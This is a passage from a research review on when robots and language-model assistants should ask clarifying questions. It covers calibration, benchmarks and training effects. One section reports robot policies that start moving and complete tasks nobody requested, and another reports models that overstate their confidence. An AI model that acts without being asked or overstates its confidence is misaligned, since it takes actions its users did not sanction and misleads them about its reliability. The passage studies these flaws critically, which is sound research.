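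If the set contains one course of action, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks the person a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take over. With $\hat q=0.8$, a system in the office would keep any option above 20%, so it would ask if it gave summaries 70% and translations 30%, but not if it gave them 95% and 5%.

The guarantee holds on average over situations like those in the examples. Half of Yuan and colleagues' instructions were ambiguous. If only 5% had been ambiguous, a robot could have mishandled all of them and still met the 85% target. The error rate also doesn't reflect how burdensome a question is or how serious a mistake is, and neither did the conservative Bayesian imitator's $\alpha$.

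The method can detect an unrecorded goal only if the verifier thinks of the alternatives. The researchers therefore have it list possible intentions $\theta$ behind the instruction $\mathcal L$ before it rates the options $y$:

$$P(y\mid\mathcal L)=\sum_{\theta}P(y\mid\theta)\,P(\theta\mid\mathcal L)$$

For example, a person might ask the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. If all ten proposals use the right-hand hole, a verifier that rates them directly will choose that hole with high confidence. A verifier that first accounts for the possibility that the person may be left-handed will give some probability to "none of the above". The formula averages over hidden values, as a clone's does, but this robot uses the average to decide whether to ask.

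When a real robot arm sorted a cup into one of two bins, an uncalibrated verifier raised the success rate by 45 percentage points when the instruction was clear and by 15 when it was ambiguous. Asking clarifying questions added another 15 points when the instruction was ambiguous. There were only 20 ambiguous trials, so each 15-point gain amounts to three trials.

The researchers also measured how much of each run a person had to control. They compared their method with EnsembleDAgger and with HG-DAgger, in which a person watches and intervenes at will.

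| Task | Yuan and colleagues' method | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Block into a hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Simulated nut onto a peg | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

A question in words counted as a single step of control, which favours the method that asks questions. EnsembleDAgger's high figures still illustrate another weakness of asking for help when copies of the policy disagree. There are many good ways to grasp a cup, so the copies can disagree about the movement even when the task is clear.

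### Robots that start without being asked

In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether cloned robot policies wait when they don't know what to do. They used six models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They ran each model from 200 starting positions in a simulated kitchen where ten tasks were possible, and left the instruction blank.

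All six models started moving in every episode. Five of them often completed a task that nobody had requested, in 30.5% to 94% of episodes depending on the model. The researchers attribute this to the training data. Each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is done, so the data contain no examples of waiting for an instruction. Some developers also delete the moments when the robot is still.

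Two related experiments show how much these models rely on the scene to guess the task. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model on images without instructions. It succeeded 86% to 99.6% of the time where each scene went with one task, but 9.8% of the time in the ten-task kitchen, where a model that received instructions succeeded 97.4% of the time. Choosing a task at random or always doing the same one would each produce about 9.8%. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a simple classifier could identify the category of prompt from the models' internal states with over 99% accuracy, although the prompt often made little difference to what the models did. Similarly, the language models that misjudged when to search the web contained relevant information that didn't determine their behaviour.

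Jang and colleagues tried three remedies. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of the six models from moving. They had more success with a gate that compares the movements planned for the given instruction with those planned for a blank one, and holds the robot still if the two are nearly the same. The gate kept five of the six models still when instructions were blank or meaningless. It should also work for a message like "the usual, please" if the robot gets no more information from it than from a blank instruction.

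The third remedy changed the demonstrations in 15% of training samples, where the researchers replaced the instruction with a blank, a vague sentence or random letters and made holding still the correct action. The retrained model never completed a task on such inputs, and it followed ordinary instructions about as well as before. But only one of three training runs kept the arm reliably in place, and the retrained models still started moving when the instruction described something impossible. They had learned to recognise inputs that weren't tasks, which is easier than recognising when they can't act on a proper-sounding request.

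### Assistants that could ask but seldom do

A text-based assistant can easily ask what a person wants. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested five language models on online shopping and on household tasks in a text-based simulation. He made half of the requests incomplete, for example by removing a colour or by changing "put a mug on the desk" to "put a mug somewhere". The models could ask for clarification at any step, and if the request was incomplete, asking gave them the full version. Each combination of model, method and task set covered 100 tasks.

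All five models overstated their chances of success. GPT-5.1's stated confidence consistently exceeded its success rate, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points depending on the tasks and the prompt.

A single confidence score can't show whether a model is unsure about its next step or about what the user wants. Matsnev therefore had the models separately rate how incomplete the request was, from 0 to 1, and question the user if the rating reached 0.5. The table shows how often they asked when a request was incomplete.

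| Model | Shopping, one rating | Shopping, separate ratings | Household, one rating | Household, separate ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.5% | 10.5% | 26% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 10% | 70% | 90% | 93% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 83% | 4.5% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 6% | 51% | 30% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% | 26% | 20% | 73% |

Separate ratings made the models ask more, but not always when the request was incomplete. In the shopping tasks, 25% to 69% of the requests they asked about were incomplete, compared with about 50% if they had asked at random. The scoring may partly explain the low figures, because it counts every original request as complete, even if it left a real choice open. In the household tasks, the share was 56% to 94%. Asking more didn't guarantee better results, as DeepSeek's success rate on the household tasks fell from 54% to 23% with separate ratings.

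The incomplete requests were artificial too. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people leave out what seems obvious to them, rather than omitting details at random. A system can often fill in these obvious details correctly, so it has to distinguish the omissions it can safely fill from those it can't.

### A reliable partner and an unreliable one

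In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had models build structures from coloured blocks on the instructions of two speakers. Each speaker gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out the colour or number of blocks. The natural assumption is that the missing detail is the same as in the previous structure. This was always right for one speaker, Pia, but wrong in eight of the 12 cases for the other, Lisa. The model saw the correct structure after each attempt, so it could learn that the assumption was less reliable for Lisa.

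In the first experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and couldn't ask questions. On the incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia. The difference was 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5.

In the second, a model earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question, which always got a correct answer. If the model is right with probability $p$, building without asking earns $20p-10$ points on average, while asking first earns 5. It should therefore ask if $p$ is below 75%. Once a model knows the speakers, it should always ask Lisa about a missing detail and never ask Pia.

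| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 had noticed Lisa's unreliability best in the first experiment, yet it never asked her anything. The natural assumption about what Lisa meant is right only a third of the time, so acting on it loses an average of 3.3 points per incomplete instruction, while asking would have gained 5. Over 12 instructions, the difference is 100 points. Gemini made the opposite mistake and gave up nearly 60 points to ask Pia questions. In a pilot with no penalty for asking, the models asked about almost every incomplete instruction, so they could recognise that something was missing. They were bad at weighing the penalty for asking against what they had learned about the speaker.

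People did adjust to the speaker. In an earlier version, half of the human participants (40 people) asked at least one question. They asked questions on 37% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's, though they got no answers. The comparison with the models isn't exact, because asking took people only the effort of typing. The models' figures also come from just four orderings of the instructions.

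### Combining words and actions

A person's behaviour may answer a question before the system asks it. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, designed a cooking robot that combines a vague request, such as "something sweet and healthy", with what the person does next. A language model proposes possible dishes and scores how well each fits the evidence. The robot asks a question if

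$$-\sum_g p(g)\log p(g)\;>\;C(t)\log n$$

where $p(g)$ is the probability of dish $g$, $n$ is the number of plausible dishes and $C(t)$ is the cost of interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then declines. The left side is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. With two options at 70% and 30%, the robot asks if $C(t)$ is below 0.88. At 95% and 5%, it asks only if $C(t)$ is below 0.29. The rule considers the burden of a question but not the harm of a mistake, so it would treat the choice of a sauce like the deletion of a folder.

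The robot picks the question whose answer should reduce the entropy most. "Warm or chilled?" separates oatmeal from a parfait, for example.

The researchers ran 967 simulated sessions with 30 recipes that the robot didn't know in advance. Its best guess was right at 49.8% of steps when it used actions alone and 56.4% when a small language model used the request alone. Combining the two raised this only to 57.5%, but the right dish was among the robot's top three guesses 98% of the time, so questions could identify it. With about 1.9 questions per session, the best guess was right at 75% to 79% of steps, depending on the language model. The robot also added fewer unnecessary cooking steps.

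These simulated people never made mistakes. The researchers tried the robot with real people only three times, all with members of their own research group. In one trial, a person was gathering vegetables, and the robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl. The person answered "the bowl," so the robot expected a salad. The researchers counted questions and measured accuracy, but they didn't test whether the probabilities the robot used to decide whether to ask were calibrated.

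For *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had 348 participants wear camera glasses and act out 165 scripts, which produced 3,477 recordings. Each script had a known goal, such as finding out whether an item can be recycled. The models also received transcribed speech, invented calendar and message data, and summaries of the wearer's earlier recordings.

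On a subset where sight and sound were enough to identify the goal, people picked the right one from four similar options 93% of the time, and the best model did so 84% of the time. Models did much worse when they had to propose the goal themselves. GPT-4.1 did best, with an average relevance score of 55%, where a borderline goal counted as half. A system that must ask a useful question faces this harder task, because it has no list of options that includes the right goal.

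The benchmark measures accuracy, and none of the models in it could ask questions. It also assumes the wearer has already called on the assistant, so it doesn't test whether a system can recognise when the wearer doesn't want help.

### Training systems to ask, and what follows the question

Developers can train a model to ask when instructions are vague. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including clear instructions. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask about programming tasks matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Its training favoured relevant questions that a user could answer. Asking more questions often failed to improve the results or made them worse, because the answers added irrelevant material.

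Asking a good question doesn't help if the system then misuses the answer. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models quickly learned when to ask through supervised fine-tuning, but had more trouble answering correctly after the user replied.

Questions can also change how carefully people check the result. *Is That Clear?* (2026) had 180 participants review text from a language model, some of which contained deliberate errors. When the model had asked clarifying questions first, participants agreed with the erroneous paragraph 66% of the time, compared with 57% when it had not, and reported the error 30% of the time, compared with 38%. With 180 erroneous responses in each condition, differences of this size could be partly due to chance. If they are real, clarifying questions make people trust the text more even when it contains errors. A test that counts only whether the system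 asked would not detect this effect.

### How often people and models check

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) used records of conversations rather than a purpose-built test. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations. Each time the supporter, teacher or persuader was due to speak, they had GPT-3.5 write the next message from the conversation so far. They then used GPT-4 to identify clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see".

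The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain one of these. In the emotional support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 28% of messages and the model in 11%. People asked clarifying questions in 3% of messages, and the model never did. The person and the model responded to the same history, so the gap isn't due to differences between conversations. But the models are old, and supporters may ask questions to show sympathy as well as to learn what someone wants.

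Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, examined real use of chatbots built on OpenAI's models. They report that the models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification, because users clarified in 6% of their turns and the assistants in the same chats did so in 2%. In a separate collection where a person played the assistant, the human assistants also clarified in 2% of turns, so the threefold difference doesn't show that models ask for clarification less than people in the same role.

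Other figures from the logs suggest that the chatbots did misjudge what users wanted. Restatements and corrections made up 23% of users' turns with the chatbots, compared with 7% with the human assistants. The chatbots also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Differences in the tasks between the collections may explain some of this. Giving extra material can also be a sensible hedge. For example, an assistant unsure whether a colleague wants a summary or a translation could provide both, if the colleague would rather get a longer reply than a question.

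The researchers also used the chat logs to build a benchmark of 1,740 requests, some of which call for a question. Seven models scored 23% on average, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was. The labels are uncertain, though, because they come from a program that uses only the request to predict how the user will react, and its predictions were only modestly better than chance.

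### Imitation or something else

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues also looked for the cause. They fine-tuned the model Mistral 7B on example conversations and tested it at ten points during training, measuring how well its questions and acknowledgements matched the places where human supporters used them, corrected for chance. Fine-tuning had no detectable effect on this agreement, but agreement fell steadily when they trained the model further with DPO.

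A simple explanation is that training on the preference data discourages asking, since questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred answers and 18.4% of the rejected ones. Raters may prefer a complete answer to a question because they judge one reply at a time and never see how the conversation would have continued. This dataset was synthetic, so it doesn't directly show what people prefer, but the researchers found similar declines in models trained on human feedback.

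Fine-tuning's lack of effect doesn't refute the argument about imitation, because Gao predicts that a clone will ask as often as its demonstrators, not as often as a human counsellor. Only 12% of the example conversations, which were also synthetic, contained a question from the assistant. Nobody varied how much the demonstrators knew about the users' goals.

Other explanations are possible. A model may not notice that a request is incomplete, although the free questions in Bila and colleagues' pilot suggest that this isn't the main problem for recent models. A company may also have instructed its chatbot to answer directly, and the researchers who studied the chat logs couldn't see one of the two services' instructions. Prompting alone can change how often a model asks. When Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask more, its follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of messages,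 well above the human rate, but their timing hardly improved.

Researchers could isolate the effect of imitation by having two groups of assistants handle the same requests, some clear and some ambiguous. One group would know what each sender wanted, while the other would see only the message and could ask. The researchers would then fine-tune a copy of the same base model on each group's records, without preference training. If Gao is right, the copy trained on the informed group's records will guess on ambiguous requests, and the other copy will ask.

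Researchers would also need to train a third copy on the informed group's records, with the same number of questions inserted at random. Without it, they could not rule out that the second copy had only learned to ask more often, as GPT-3.5 did when prompted. They could then give all three copies the same preference training, once with raters who see a single reply and once with raters who see the whole conversation, to measure how much the raters contribute.

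Jang and colleagues' third remedy is the closest existing experiment. Their retrained robots started from the same model and demonstrations as a comparison robot, and differed only in the added samples of holding still. The experiment shows that adding the missing behaviour to the demonstrations changes what a clone does. But the researchers added that behaviour themselves, so the experiment does not show whether demonstrators who knew less would have supplied it.
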